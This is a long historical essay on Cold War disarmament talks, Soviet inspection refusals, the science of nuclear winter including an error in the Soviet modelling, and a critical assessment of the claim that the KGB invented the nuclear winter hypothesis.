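Scientists tried to reduce the need for on-site inspections. At the 1962 Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial East–West meetings, three Americans and three Soviets outlined a large system of automatic recording stations, according to the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). That winter Khrushchev agreed to a few foreign inspections a year. Kennedy's negotiators lowered their demand but still wanted more, and neither side would close the remaining gap of a handful of inspections.

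In the summer of 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union gave up on banning underground tests and, with Britain, signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. McCloy had suggested a similar bargain to Khrushchev two years earlier. Moscow was willing to sign a treaty that required no inspectors, which suggests that its objection to inspectors had been more than an excuse.

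### Did every plan contain a "joker"?

The political scientists John Spanier and Joseph Nogee argued in the early 1960s that both superpowers treated disarmament talks as a game. Each would propose a plan with many attractive features and one clause, the "joker", that the rival had to refuse. When the rival rejected the whole plan, the side that proposed it could blame the rival for the arms race.

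Several Soviet clauses fit this description. The 1956–57 demand to close foreign bases would have sent American forces back across the Atlantic while Soviet forces remained on the same continent as Western Europe. But Bulganin dropped that demand at Geneva, which is odd if it was meant to guarantee refusal. The limit on smaller armies may look like its replacement, since NATO was counting on West German troops, but fourteen years after the German invasion, Moscow had reasons besides propaganda to want a small German army. Andrei Gromyko, then a delegate and later foreign minister, also pointed out in 1956 that the West itself had earlier proposed the ceiling of 150,000 to 200,000 men.

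Open Skies fits the thesis at least as well. It asked a secretive police state to open its territory to American cameras and did not abolish any weapons. The 1961 telegram from McCloy and Dean also shows how much public relations mattered in Washington. They argued that agreement would break the "Soviet monopoly on general and complete disarmament", and that refusal would make the United States look as if it wanted a pretext. But they were arguing to remove the one sentence that Moscow could not accept, and negotiators who wanted Moscow to refuse would have kept it.

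Spanier and Nogee explain much about how the two governments packaged their plans, but their thesis is a poor test of sincerity. A clause that the rival cannot accept may also be one that the proposer needs. Washington, for example, would have wanted to count retained missiles even if the negotiations had received no publicity.

### The troop cuts

The best evidence for Khrushchev's sincerity is that he reduced the Soviet army without a treaty. In 1958 the *Memorandum of the Soviet Government on Measures in the Field of Disarmament*, a United Nations document, claimed cuts of 2,140,000 men in three years. Moscow had announced a cut of 1.2 million in 1956 and another of 300,000 in January 1958, which leaves 640,000 for 1955. No foreign inspector verified these numbers. *This Day In History* puts the total at nearly 2 million, with close to 3 million men still in the Soviet forces afterwards.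 In January 1960 Khrushchev announced a further cut of 1.2 million.

In his note of December 1959, Khrushchev explained why he wanted the last troop cut, for which he had suggested 1 to 1.5 million men. He thought that missiles and hydrogen bombs made a huge army irrational, and that the economy could use the money spent on soldiers, while rivals who kept large armies would weaken their own economies. He also hoped to impress foreigners, because he saw that the largest army in the world frightened even "honest people" in the West, who feared that a Soviet disarmament offer might be a "tactical move". Time's *Russia* also connects the cut with a labour shortage.

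These reasons make the cuts weaker evidence of sincerity than their size suggests. Khrushchev told his colleagues that the country would lose no security, and a leader who only wanted a more modern army might have made the same decision. But the cuts are some evidence against the Western fear that the Soviet Union was preparing to overrun Western Europe with infantry and tanks, because a government planning such an invasion would have found it much harder to send millions of soldiers home.

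They also caused Khrushchev political trouble in Moscow. He expected comrades to object to disarming while the enemy did not, and he knew that the state would have to provide for the officers it discharged. On 8 July 1961, according to Real Time 1960s' *Tough Talk from Khrushchev*, he suspended the reductions, blaming the Western build-up over Berlin. Irwin Halpern's CIA study, *Khrushchev's Role in the Current Controversy Over Soviet Defense Policy*, found that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 then strengthened the advocates of higher military spending. Khrushchev would probably not have had to defend the policy so much within the leadership if it had been purely for show.

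### Hiding weakness

Khrushchev had another reason to keep inspectors out. At the launch sites, they would have seen that he was exaggerating the Soviet missile force. He told the Presidium in 1959 that the Soviet Union had enough missiles to "literally shock the entire world", and he boasted in public as well. The Soviet Union had a growing number of missiles that could hit Western Europe, but in 1959–61 it had only a handful that could reach the United States. American politicians were meanwhile arguing about a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour.

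He may have come close to admitting this to McCloy. In the English translation of the minutes, he warned that American inspectors might "possibly think that you have less" than they had thought, and then lose interest in disarmament. If "you" is a slip for "we", he was telling an American envoy that inspectors might find the Soviet arsenal smaller than expected. If the translation is right, he feared that the Americans would find themselves behind and arm faster. He was clearer in his memoirs, where he recalled that inspectors would have discovered Soviet weakness, which might have encouraged the West to attack. This motive does not flatter him, which makes it more credible, since retired leaders often make their motives look better in retrospect.

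A refusal of inspection is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be planning to cheat or to be honest but weak. If a cheat would refuse inspectors 95 per cent of the time and an honest weak state 90 per cent, a refusal raises the probability of cheating only from 50 to about 51 per cent. Acceptance is rarer but more informative, because it raises the probability of honesty from 50 to about 67 per cent.

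A Soviet proposal of March 1956 offers some support for the explanation from weakness, because it suggests that Moscow was willing to show foreigners the forces in which it was strong. The proposal left out nuclear disarmament and would have given inspectors unlimited access to military units, bases, conventional arms depots and conventional weapons factories, starting a month before the first reductions. Clemens and Griffiths note that most commentators overlooked this. The West never tested the offer, so nobody knows whether Moscow would have allowed the inspections.

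But military weakness does not fully explain why the Soviet Union refused intrusive inspection on its territory until 1986–87. By the 1970s its missile force matched the American one, and American satellites had been photographing it for years. The Soviet Union was also a police state that hid harvest failures and prison camps from its own citizens, so it had reasons to keep foreigners out that had little to do with missiles.

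## What did nuclear winter research find, and what did Soviet scientists add?

Khrushchev's offers concerned armies and missiles, which inspectors could at least have tried to count. The Soviet warnings of 1983 rested on computer simulations, so a foreign government judging them had to ask how good the science was and who had done it.

Western scientists proposed the nuclear winter hypothesis and supplied almost all the data. Soviet scientists added an early simulation of the whole atmosphere, some physics from the study of Mars and, several years later, measurements of smoke. The temperatures they quoted most often were too low, because two of them had made a mistake about smoke's absorption of light. After one of the two corrected it in 1985, the predicted winter was shorter and milder.

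### From a burning city to a failed harvest

Nuclear explosions over cities would start huge fires. Burning buildings and fuel give off soot, which absorbs sunlight far better than dust does, and the heat of the fires carries it upwards. Sunlight then warms the sooty air several kilometres up instead of the ground, and the ground cools. Warm air on top of cold air is stable, so less air rises, less rain forms and the soot stays up longer. The sun may also heat the soot enough to lift it into the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out.

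Harvests can fail without a deep freeze. The CIA assessment of December 1984 gives the example of Tambora, an Indonesian volcano that erupted in 1815. The Earth cooled by only about 1 °C on average, but frosts ruined crops in the United States and Europe the next year.

Until 1982, researchers studying the long-term effects of nuclear war focused mainly on radioactive fallout and damage to the ozone layer. That year Paul Crutzen, a chemist at the Max Planck Institute in Mainz, and John Birks of the University of Colorado pointed out in the Swedish journal Ambio that everyone had overlooked the smoke from fires. They assumed that a million square kilometres of forest would burn and estimated that the smoke could block 50 to 99 per cent of sunlight. Goure (1986), in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*, also credits them with predicting a marked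 drop in temperature. But Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, write that Crutzen and Birks did not comment on whether the surface would cool or warm.

The five TTAPS authors calculated the temperatures. They had started from spacecraft data on Martian dust storms, which warm the upper air and chill the ground, and added smoke after Crutzen and Birks drew attention to it. In their base case, as the CIA summarised it, the two sides explode 10,400 weapons totalling 5,000 megatons, about a fifth of that yield on cities and industry. The explosions and fires put about 225 million tons of smoke and 960 million tons of fine dust into the air. The northern middle latitudes lose over 95 per cent of their sunlight for more than a week, and temperatures stay below freezing for about three months. *Climate and Smoke*, a later review by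 Turco, Toon and colleagues, restated the predicted cooling as 10 to 25 °C on average over land and 30 to 35 °C in continental interiors.

*Nuclear winter*, published in Science, called its results "necessarily imprecise". Its model used a single column of air, as if every place on land were in the middle of a continent. It also used the average sunlight for the whole year, so it did not account for the season in which the war took place. Finally, it assumed that the smoke spread evenly at once, whereas real smoke would be patchy for at least the first weeks.

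The most surprising TTAPS case involved only 100 megatons. A thousand weapons of 100 kilotons each strike about 100 cities, and the land at first cools about as much as in the base case but recovers much sooner. Burning cities produce a lot of soot, so a small attack aimed entirely at them can cool the climate more than a large one on missile silos. Sagan (1983), writing in Foreign Affairs, concluded that the superpowers would have to cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size to rule out a climatic catastrophe. However, the American agencies noted that TTAPS had used different assumptions about smoke for the 100-megaton case, so the two cases differed in more than yield and targets.

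### How much light gets through

Climate modellers describe the thickness of smoke by its optical depth, τ, a measure of how strongly a layer blocks light. In the simplest version, with the sun directly overhead and no light scattered back into the beam, the share that passes through is

transmitted light = e^(−τ), where e is about 2.718.

At an optical depth of 1, about 37 per cent of the light gets through. At 2.2 it is 11 per cent, at 3 it is 5 per cent, and at 7 it is about 0.1 per cent.

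The formula helps explain why a war a hundred times smaller could look almost as bad. The Soviet modellers gave the smoke an optical depth of 7 after a 10,000-megaton war and 3 after the 100-megaton attack on cities. At a depth of 3, smoke already blocks 95 per cent of the sunlight, so more smoke can block only the remaining 5 per cent. Their model therefore produced the same maximum average cooling in both cases, about 15 °C. The main difference was how long the cold lasted, about a year after the larger war and about 90 days after the smaller one.

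Smoke absorbs some light, which heats the smoke, and scatters some. Much of the scattered light still reaches the ground and warms it. "Extinction" optical depth counts both absorption and scattering, while "absorption" optical depth leaves out scattering. A modeller who uses the extinction figure where the absorption figure belongs will simulate a world that is much too dark and cold.

### The Moscow simulation

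Aleksandrov was a mathematician, but his superiors moved him into climate research in the 1970s. He visited the United States in 1978 and again in the early 1980s under a scientific exchange agreement unrelated to nuclear winter. He brought home versions of American climate models. By April 1983 he had a draft of the TTAPS results. In August he and Georgiy Stenchikov, a colleague at the Computing Centre of the Academy of Sciences, had a paper ready for a conference in Erice, Sicily. The CIA considered this speed highly unusual for Soviet science and thought that Velikhov had found them the resources.

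The Soviet scientists' model of the atmosphere was based on an American design from 1971 that was already rather out of date. It divided the air into two layers, up to a height of about 12 kilometres, and the globe into cells of 12 degrees of latitude by 15 degrees of longitude. Near the equator, each cell was about 1,300 by 1,700 kilometres, so the model used one temperature for an area larger than Mexico. They ran it on a BESM-6, a Soviet computer with less memory than an IBM personal computer. Simulating a year took many hours, which an American Cray-1 could have done in about eight minutes.

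The Soviet model covered latitude, longitude and height, whereas the TTAPS model had only height, so the Soviet one could show winds and regional differences. It also let the upper ocean cool and give up heat, while the first American simulations held sea temperature fixed. In 1984 Aleksandrov and Stenchikov added a third improvement, ahead of similar American work, by letting the winds carry the smoke. In *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (1985), Goure had found no new Soviet contribution, but a year later he credited Soviet scientists with all three improvements.

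The amount of smoke was the most uncertain number in the calculation, and Aleksandrov and Stenchikov took theirs from the Western papers. The Soviet claim of independent confirmation, which Sagan endorsed in 1983, therefore did not hold for the smoke. They could still test whether the cold would persist once the model included winds and a warm ocean. The TTAPS paper had left both out, and a critic could reasonably have expected them to prevent the freeze. In the Soviet simulation, land temperatures still fell far below freezing.

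The Soviet team's result was useful, but American researchers soon backed it up. Robock and colleagues note that Michael MacCracken, at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, used a similar model in 1983 and got similar results. In 1984, a group at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado supported the finding with its own three-dimensional model.

### The error and its correction

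The Soviet simulation was also biased towards cold. The fullest account of its faults comes from Leon Goure, an analyst who worked under contract to the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. The agency had an interest in the matter, but Goure relied on published papers and reports of scientific meetings, and took his technical criticism from specialists such as MacCracken.

Goure wrote that Aleksandrov and Stenchikov chose the most extreme inputs they could find in the Western literature. They used a war of 10,000 megatons instead of the TTAPS base case of 5,000, and Crutzen and Birks's million square kilometres of burning forest instead of the half million in TTAPS. Aleksandrov said he used 10,000 megatons because it had been the base case in an early TTAPS draft. This is plausible, since he had worked from a draft, but it does not explain why he kept the figure after TTAPS was published with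 a lower one.

The more serious fault was that Aleksandrov and Stenchikov read the TTAPS extinction figure as absorption, and so overstated absorption by a factor of three. MacCracken calculated that the result was equivalent to putting about 1,000 million tons of smoke into the air, more than four times the TTAPS amount. Robock and colleagues write that the Soviet model used only 150 million tons. The gap may arise partly because the lower figure is the smoke the modellers meant to put in, while the higher is the smoke that would actually absorb so much light. But tripling 150 million tons gives only 450 million, so this cannot account for the whole gap.

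A mathematician new to the subject could easily have made such a mistake in a hurry. Its persistence is harder to excuse, because Western scientists repeatedly pointed it out and it appeared again in the Soviet papers of 1984. With moving smoke, the uncorrected model predicted that temperatures in parts of the tropics would drop by tens of degrees.

In the second half of 1985, Stenchikov and P. Carl, of the East German Academy of Sciences, published a corrected version. The average absorption depth had been roughly three times too high, so they cut it from 7 to 2.2. In the simple formula, this lets through about 120 times as much light. They also started the smoke in a narrower band of latitudes, kept more of it in the lower atmosphere and let rain remove it at various rates.

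In their main case, the land of the Northern Hemisphere cooled by 8 or 9 °C on average, instead of 15 °C, and temperatures returned to normal after about 50 days. When they placed some of the smoke higher up, the average cooling was about 10 °C and lasted about 70 days. The model still showed drops of 20 to 40 °C in the middle of North America, Eastern Europe, Scandinavia and Siberia. Stenchikov concluded that even the milder case would have dire ecological consequences. A fall of 20 °C in the growing season would certainly destroy a grain harvest, although the model is too coarse for its regional figures to be very reliable.

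Goure's charge that Soviet writers then ignored the correction is a little too sweeping, though he has good examples. In January 1986 Velikhov wrote in a Moscow weekly that temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere would fall by about 30 to 50 °C within days, a figure he took from the 1983 calculation. But Velikhov also edited the book in which Stenchikov published a summary of the new results. By Goure's own account, Yuri Svirezhev, who led a study of ecological effects at the same computing centre, used the 1985 estimates of how smoke would move between the hemispheres, though he kept the 1983 temperatures. The correction was available in English to anyone who read the literature, but the best-known Soviet spokesmen kept quoting the older, more frightening numbers.

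### Martian dust and Soviet doubts

Georgy Golitsyn and Aleksandr Ginzburg, of the Academy's Institute of Atmospheric Physics, have a better claim to independence. Both had published work on dust in the Martian atmosphere in 1973, ten years before TTAPS. They adapted that work into a simple model of a smoky Earth with two levels of air. As on Mars, the particles warmed the air and blocked sunlight from reaching the ground. Golitsyn also expected severe droughts, because the still, stable air would drop most of its rain over the oceans. However, he and Ginzburg took their smoke estimates from Western papers too, mainly from Crutzen and Birks. They therefore had their own reasons to think a given amount of smoke would cool the ground, but no evidence of their own about how much smoke a nuclear war would produce.

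The Soviet Union was well placed to supply that evidence because it had carried out large atmospheric nuclear tests and had vast forest fires. At the Washington conference in 1983, Sagan asked Soviet scientists for measurements of particles from the tests and smoke from big fires, and asked which kinds of war they thought likely. They provided none of this. Nikita Moiseyev, deputy director of the computing centre, told American visitors in 1984 that his colleagues had put off work on large fires because it was too difficult.

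Forest and peat fires in Siberia in the summer of 1915 provided a natural experiment on the effects of smoke. The smoke spread over some 6.8 million square kilometres and cut August sunlight by 35 per cent, equivalent to an optical depth of about 0.4. Crops suffered, but average surface temperatures apparently hardly changed. The smoke was much thinner than in the war simulations and stayed over one region, so this does not refute nuclear winter. Golitsyn and Ginzburg re-examined the fires in 1986 and argued that the burnt area was only a tenth of what had been reported. They also acknowledged that forest smoke has different properties from the smoke of a burning city.

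Two older Soviet scientists questioned the calculations in front of American visitors at a meeting in Moscow in August 1984. One of them, the leading climatologist Mikhail Budyko, said that small differences in how models represented the atmosphere could change the results greatly, and that scientists needed more research before treating the predictions as final. He complained of too much duplication and wanted to test the idea against the climate record and past mass extinctions. Moiseyev, of the computing centre, told the same meeting that the question had largely been answered, so Budyko's remarks amounted to a criticism of the centre.

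Kirill Kondratyev, a specialist in atmospheric radiation, objected to some of the assumptions in this research. He inferred from satellite data that pollution seldom rises above the clouds, so rain could clean the air. He thought that the Tunguska explosion of 1908, when an object from space blew up over Siberia, had destroyed about 5 per cent of the ozone layer, not the 30 per cent that Turco's group had estimated. But he agreed that nuclear war would be catastrophic. He calculated from the temperature record of the years of nuclear testing that, even without smoke, nitrogen oxides from a 10,000-megaton war would cool the Northern Hemisphere by nearly 10 °C. In 1986 he added that areas near the explosions might first go through a "nuclear summer".

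Goure had found no dissent in Soviet publications up to 1984, but a party line that nobody may question looks much like a consensus from abroad. Budyko and Kondratyev show that Soviet experts did not all think alike, and that at least some of them could say so to foreigners.

Soviet scientists eventually measured smoke. In *The "nuclear winter" theory development in the works of G.S. Golitsyn*, Ginzburg lists ten papers from one 1988 issue of the Academy's journal of atmospheric physics, most of them on the optical properties of smoke. Goure finished his report in 1986, so he could not have considered them. Ginzburg describes his own institute's work and stresses Golitsyn's importance, but his list also includes reports that Golitsyn wrote with MacCracken for the World Meteorological Organization. MacCracken knew the faults of the early Soviet modelling as well as anyone, and he evidently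 still found Golitsyn worth working with.

### What scientists think now

By 1986, newer American models at Livermore and in Colorado predicted milder effects than TTAPS had. R.D. Small and B.W. Bush, at a Californian research company, had calculated that fires outside cities would give off less than a tenth of the smoke that earlier studies assumed. Other researchers found that a war in winter would cool the land relatively little. But the CIA had already warned in its assessment that even if the early estimates were ten times too high, the cooling might still damage crops in some areas.

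Robock and his colleagues, the theory's main advocates today, give these milder results little space in their history. They emphasise that the TTAPS group reviewed the evidence in 1990 and still thought a nuclear winter possible.

Research then nearly stopped until 2007, when Robock and colleagues returned to the subject with a modern climate model that had 23 layers reaching to 80 kilometres, included a full ocean and could simulate a decade. They found that sunlight heats the soot and lifts it so high that it stays up for years. Earlier models were too shallow or too brief to show this. For a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, they estimated 5 million tons of soot and a global cooling of more than 1 °C. With 150 million tons, which they think the American and Russian arsenals can still produce, much of the Northern Hemisphere would freeze in summer. A second,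 more detailed model removed the soot faster but produced at least as much cooling.

They have also estimated that by the end of the second year, about 255 million people would have no food in the smallest case and more than 5 billion in the largest. They assumed that countries would stop trading food altogether and, in the largest case, that 4,400 weapons would strike urban targets.

A climate model can show what soot does once it is high in the air, but the modellers have to supply the amount. They get it by multiplying four estimates: how much there is to burn in a city, what share of that burns, how much soot the fire produces per tonne burned, and what share of the soot rises above the rain. If each estimate were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the final amount would be 16 times too high or too low.

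Robock and colleagues argue that smoke reached the stratosphere from the fires in San Francisco in 1906 and Hiroshima in 1945, and from recent forest fires. This is good evidence that soot can rise that high, but much weaker evidence of how much would do so from a modern city, which contains more concrete and less wood than Hiroshima did. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) describes scientists as divided.

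In 2021, Congress requested the outside study that became the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It examined four cases, from a single explosion to a large exchange, but left out radioactive fallout. The committee found major uncertainties and gaps in the data at every stage between the explosion and its effects on people. It recommended that American agencies support projects in which different groups model the same cases and compare results. When presenting the study, the committee also urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the whole range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

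## Did the KGB invent nuclear winter or exploit it?

The KGB almost certainly did not invent nuclear winter. The claim that it did comes from one defector repeating what others had told him, and it conflicts with the published record on most points that can be checked. There is much better evidence that Soviet officials and scientists picked up an American hypothesis in 1983, exaggerated it and used it against American weapons programmes.

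### Tretyakov's claim

Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer, defected to the United States in 2000, and the journalist Pete Earley told his story in *Comrade J* (2008). According to Tretyakov, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, wanted to stop NATO from putting Pershing II missiles in West Germany, so he ordered Soviet scientists to produce frightening research that they knew to be false.

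Tretyakov described two papers. One, by Kirill Kondratyev, was about dust storms that cooled the ground in the Karakum desert of Soviet Central Asia. Earley calls the other the "Andropov doomsday report" and attributes it to Georgy Golitsyn, Nikita Moiseyev and Vladimir Aleksandrov. The KGB supposedly kept both papers unpublished because it expected Western scientists to find them ridiculous, and instead passed the findings to contacts in Western peace, disarmament and environmental groups. It also supposedly "targeted" Ambio, the Swedish journal that in June 1982 published the article by Paul Crutzen and John Birks on smoke from nuclear fires.

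Tretyakov took no part in any of this. A former KGB official, whom he did not name, told him about it, and he said he had also researched it at the Red Banner Institute, the KGB's training school. Matt Ridley, a British science writer, repeated the story in the London Times in 2018 and quoted Tretyakov: "I was told the Soviet scientists knew this theory was completely ridiculous." So the accusation of deliberate fraud is hearsay. Tretyakov's research at the institute might have been better evidence, but he identified no document he had read there, and he has since died. In *higher education and national security* (2011), a blogger who dates his death to 13 June 2010 calls the claim unsubstantiated.

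Tretyakov's account is hearsay from a defector, but it could still be right. The FBI thought well enough of him to quote him in a 2011 paper on foreign spying at American universities, and his story is detailed enough to test.

### Do the papers exist?

Kondratyev's desert research was genuine, and he did it in the open. He measured sunlight over the Karakum in the early 1970s, in a programme that involved the US National Science Foundation and the Soviet weather service. Colorado State University published a paper by Kondratyev and an American, R.M. Welch, on the measurements in 1976, three years before NATO decided to deploy the Pershings. Nobody but Tretyakov seems to have called the work a fake.

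Ridley uses a slightly different version, taken from Rupert Darwall's book *Green Tyranny*, in which the scientists misapplied Kondratyev's older work to a nuclear war in Germany. This fits the dates better, but it makes the claim depend on the doomsday report, and nobody has produced that report or even its title. No joint paper by Golitsyn, Moiseyev and Aleksandrov is on record, though they published on climate and nuclear war with other colleagues, in journals and at international conferences. Golitsyn became interested in the subject in 1982 after reading Ambio, so in his case the Swedish journal influenced the Soviet scientist rather than the reverse.

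A secret report would not appear in a bibliography. But Tretyakov said that the KGB spread its findings through peace and environmental groups, which produce many newsletters, leaflets and speeches. If campaigners were discussing before late 1982 whether nuclear war could freeze the climate, some of that material should survive, and so far nobody has pointed to any.

The alleged research was also about the wrong substance, dust, which American scientists did not need Moscow's help to consider. The TTAPS group began studying dust in 1981, and in December of that year the US National Research Council set up a panel on the dust that a nuclear war would raise. Crutzen and Birks added smoke, which is not part of Tretyakov's story.

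### What Ambio printed

Jeannie Peterson, an editor at Ambio, asked Crutzen to write about nuclear war and the atmosphere. Earley concedes that she acted independently and that there is no reason to suspect Crutzen or Birks of knowing about a KGB operation. That leaves only the possibility that they unknowingly received false data.

If so, their article shows no sign of it. They cited data only from Western publications and mentioned no work by Kondratyev, Aleksandrov or Moiseyev. Nineteen scientists reviewed the draft, in addition to the journal's referees. Neither Tretyakov nor Earley identified any number in the article that came from Moscow.

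Two Soviets, Brezhnev's physician Yevgeni Chazov and the psychiatrist M.E. Vartanian, did write for the same collection under their own names, about how people would behave in a nuclear war. They would have been a convenient channel for planted climate research, but they wrote nothing about the climate and they too cited only Western publications.

The article would also have been an odd way to start a scare about cold, because Crutzen and Birks gave temperature only one sentence and did not predict cold in it. Ridley writes that the article predicted "bitter cold", but the sentence he quotes from it is about smoke that blocks sunlight and ruins harvests.

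The timing also doesn't fit a plan to bring protesters onto West German streets. The large Bonn rally of 1981 took place eight months before the article came out. The Washington conference that made nuclear winter famous opened after the largest marches of autumn 1983, only three weeks before the West German parliament approved the missiles.

### What the American agencies found

In a December 1984 assessment, the CIA and two other American agencies concluded that Soviet research on nuclear winter began in 1983 and derived "almost entirely from US ideas, data, and models". The agencies thought Velikhov had probably heard of the hypothesis at an international conference. They believed he saw that it could help Soviet computer science and influence foreign opinion about the arms race, and that he then probably set Aleksandrov to work on it.

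This is strong evidence against Tretyakov's account, because American intelligence would have been glad to trace nuclear winter to the KGB. The agencies had also questioned a recent defector, a Soviet scientist who knew the people and institutes involved. However, they relied mostly on scientific and diplomatic contacts, who might not have heard of a covert operation. When the CIA released the assessment in 2010, it also withheld eight pages where an annex on the Soviet nuclear winter network should be.

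The publication dates also suggest that the American work came first. Goure, the Pentagon's contract analyst, notes that a first mention of the TTAPS findings appeared in an American geophysical journal in November 1982, nine months before Aleksandrov presented his results in Sicily. Earley emphasizes that Carl Sagan cited a Soviet study in support of TTAPS at a 1983 press conference, but that study was by Aleksandrov, who had worked from a TTAPS draft.

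Goure was one of the most hostile readers of Soviet science, and his main complaint was that the Soviet modellers had borrowed nearly everything from the West. That contradicts Tretyakov's claim that the KGB invented nuclear winter.

Most likely, KGB officers later took credit for a scare that their government had only promoted, and Tretyakov believed them. Someone may even have written a secret report for Andropov. This would fit all the evidence as long as the report did not influence Crutzen, Birks or the TTAPS group, but in that case the KGB did not start the scare.

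### The Soviet campaign

The case that Moscow exploited nuclear winter does not depend on Tretyakov. The CIA described "a large, well-coordinated propaganda campaign" aimed first at foreign scientists, because the public trusted them. Moscow hoped these scientists would persuade Western voters, and eventually Western leaders, that the American arsenal was already too big and needed no new weapons.

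Soviet speakers kept returning to four themes:

- Nuclear war would be a disaster for all mankind.
- There is no effective defence against a nuclear attack.
- The arms race is making nuclear war more likely.
- The United States is mainly to blame for the arms race.

Climate research can support the first of these claims but has no bearing on the fourth. But an audience that had just heard a physicist make the first claim might be more willing to accept the fourth from him.

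Soviet scientists founded a committee for peace and against nuclear war at a conference in Moscow in May 1983, with Velikhov as chairman. The CIA listed 21 meetings on nuclear winter and related subjects between April 1983 and November 1984, in places ranging from the Vatican to Ashkhabad in Soviet Turkmenistan. At some conferences, foreign guests found that their Soviet hosts had drafted the final report before they arrived, including a statement on nuclear winter. Soviet scientists also urged Western colleagues to model wars of around 20,000 megatons, four times the main TTAPS case, although most specialists already considered 10,000 unrealistic.

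From August to October 1984, Soviet broadcasts and press releases for foreigners mentioned nuclear winter about once a week. Many of these items quoted American and British news reports, which made the hypothesis appear to have many separate sources. Soviet newspapers and broadcasters also covered it at home, usually to present the Soviet Union as the leader of the struggle for peace. They did not discuss why Moscow opposed deep cuts in its own missiles.

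"Large" may be too strong. One mention a week is not much for a state that broadcast to foreigners every day, and Western organisations ran many of the meetings on the list. The agencies also credited Soviet initiatives with a World Health Organization resolution on doctors and peace, but the organisation adopted it in May 1983, before most people had heard of nuclear winter. The agencies inferred the co-ordination from what Soviet speakers did, whereas historians of the campaign against NATO's missiles have the Central Committee's instructions. Still, a draft report waiting for the delegates is hard to explain without some planning.

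### Confirmation without data

Independent confirmation was the most useful thing Soviet scientists could offer the nuclear winter hypothesis, and they claimed to have provided it. According to Goure, the physicist Sergei Kapitsa told the Senate forum of December 1983 that the agreement between different research groups showed that the findings were credible. The next month a Soviet broadcasting magazine claimed that American and Soviet scientists had independently reached almost identical conclusions. Sagan had encouraged such claims by thanking his Soviet colleagues in print for "organizing independent confirmation".

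The American agencies called the Moscow simulation replication rather than verification because it relied on Western data, but they acknowledged that a few Western scientists considered the Soviet research original.

Soviet scientists could have made the claim true by supplying the measurements of bomb tests and large fires that Sagan had asked for in Washington. Western scientists hoped to get the fire data at meetings in Tallinn and Leningrad in the spring of 1984, but did not. That September TTAPS's lead author, Richard Turco, complained in print that eight months had produced "no substantial physical data". Moscow also showed no interest in proposals to run the Soviet and American models with the same inputs.

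Goure himself gives an innocent explanation for part of this silence. Soviet war plans and casualty estimates were secret, so a Soviet scientist could not have told Sagan which kinds of war his government thought likely. The same secrecy may have covered the test data. Secrecy is a poorer excuse for refusing to compare the models, because both sides could have used published American numbers. Perhaps the Moscow team did not want to use another 40 hours of computer time on each run. But by then they also had a reason to fear the result, since American colleagues had told them that their smoke figures were wrong.

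The best evidence of exploitation is that Soviet scientists privately admitted their errors to Western colleagues. The CIA reported that one man, whose name is redacted, did not believe the results of his own large computer models, because their assumptions were too simple. Soviet scientists expressed no such doubt in public. In August 1984 Moiseyev wrote that a war of only 100 to 150 megatons would "ensure the end of life on earth". His article appeared both through the Novosti press agency and in a newspaper in Soviet Kirgizia, so Moscow was presenting the exaggeration to Soviet readers as well as foreigners.

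Americans exaggerated too, as the agencies acknowledged. A group that included Sagan and the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in Science in December 1983 that human extinction could not be ruled out. Moiseyev went further, presenting extinction as the calculated result of a far smaller war than most scientists had in mind.

None of this shows that the Soviet scientists thought nuclear winter was a myth. A modeller can distrust his numbers and still believe the danger is real. Kondratyev, for example, expected severe cooling even without smoke, but he thought Aleksandrov and others had claimed far more than their work justified.

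### The disappearance of Aleksandrov

Aleksandrov disappeared in Madrid on 31 March 1985. He was 47 and had come to Spain two days earlier for an international disarmament meeting in Córdoba.

In il manifesto's *Vladimir Aleksandrov's inconvenient climate predictions*, the Italian historian of science Giulia Rispoli reconstructs what she can of Aleksandrov's disappearance. He normally drank in moderation but seems to have been drunk for most of his stay. On the night of the conference, people picked him up off the pavement and took him back to his hotel in Madrid, where he kept drinking. Witnesses last saw him late that night, staggering between the hotel and a bingo hall. The next morning, Soviet embassy officials knocked at his door and got no answer. Pulitzer Center's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016) gives a slightly different account, in which he disappeared on his way back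 to the embassy after his talk.

People have suggested that he defected, that the KGB killed him because he was about to defect, or that the CIA removed him because he had used American supercomputers and campaigned against nuclear weapons. Defection is unlikely. He left a wife and daughter in Moscow, and he never turned up in the West. Rispoli found that he adored his family, lived well and could travel to the West more freely than most Soviet scientists. She found no concrete evidence for the other two theories. He was very drunk and alone at night in a foreign city, so an accident or an ordinary robbery is also possible, but there is no proof of either.

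Michael MacCracken, the Livermore climate scientist who had put Aleksandrov up in his home, told the Pulitzer Center that Aleksandrov's disappearance was "still a cold case". The journalist Andrew Revkin, who profiled him at length in 1986, thinks Aleksandrov is almost certainly dead.

MacCracken also recalled giving a brunch at his house so that Aleksandrov could meet local clergy, which the town newspaper reported as a "secret talk". Three months later, in Moscow, Aleksandrov introduced him to an "Uncle Yuri", whom MacCracken took for a KGB man and who wanted to hear about the brunch from him. The KGB was evidently watching Aleksandrov, as it would be expected to watch any Soviet scientist who spent months in America. But if Uncle Yuri had to check the story with an American host, he was probably monitoring Aleksandrov more than directing him.

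Aleksandrov's disappearance is not evidence of where nuclear winter came from. By 1985 several American groups had done their own calculations, so killing him could not have protected a hoax or suppressed a discovery.

### How the claim persists

Tretyakov's story passed from Earley's book to Darwall's, and from there to Ridley's column. Ridley added that Tretyakov's colleagues might have exaggerated their role and that nobody could now be certain, but later versions of the story omit these caveats.

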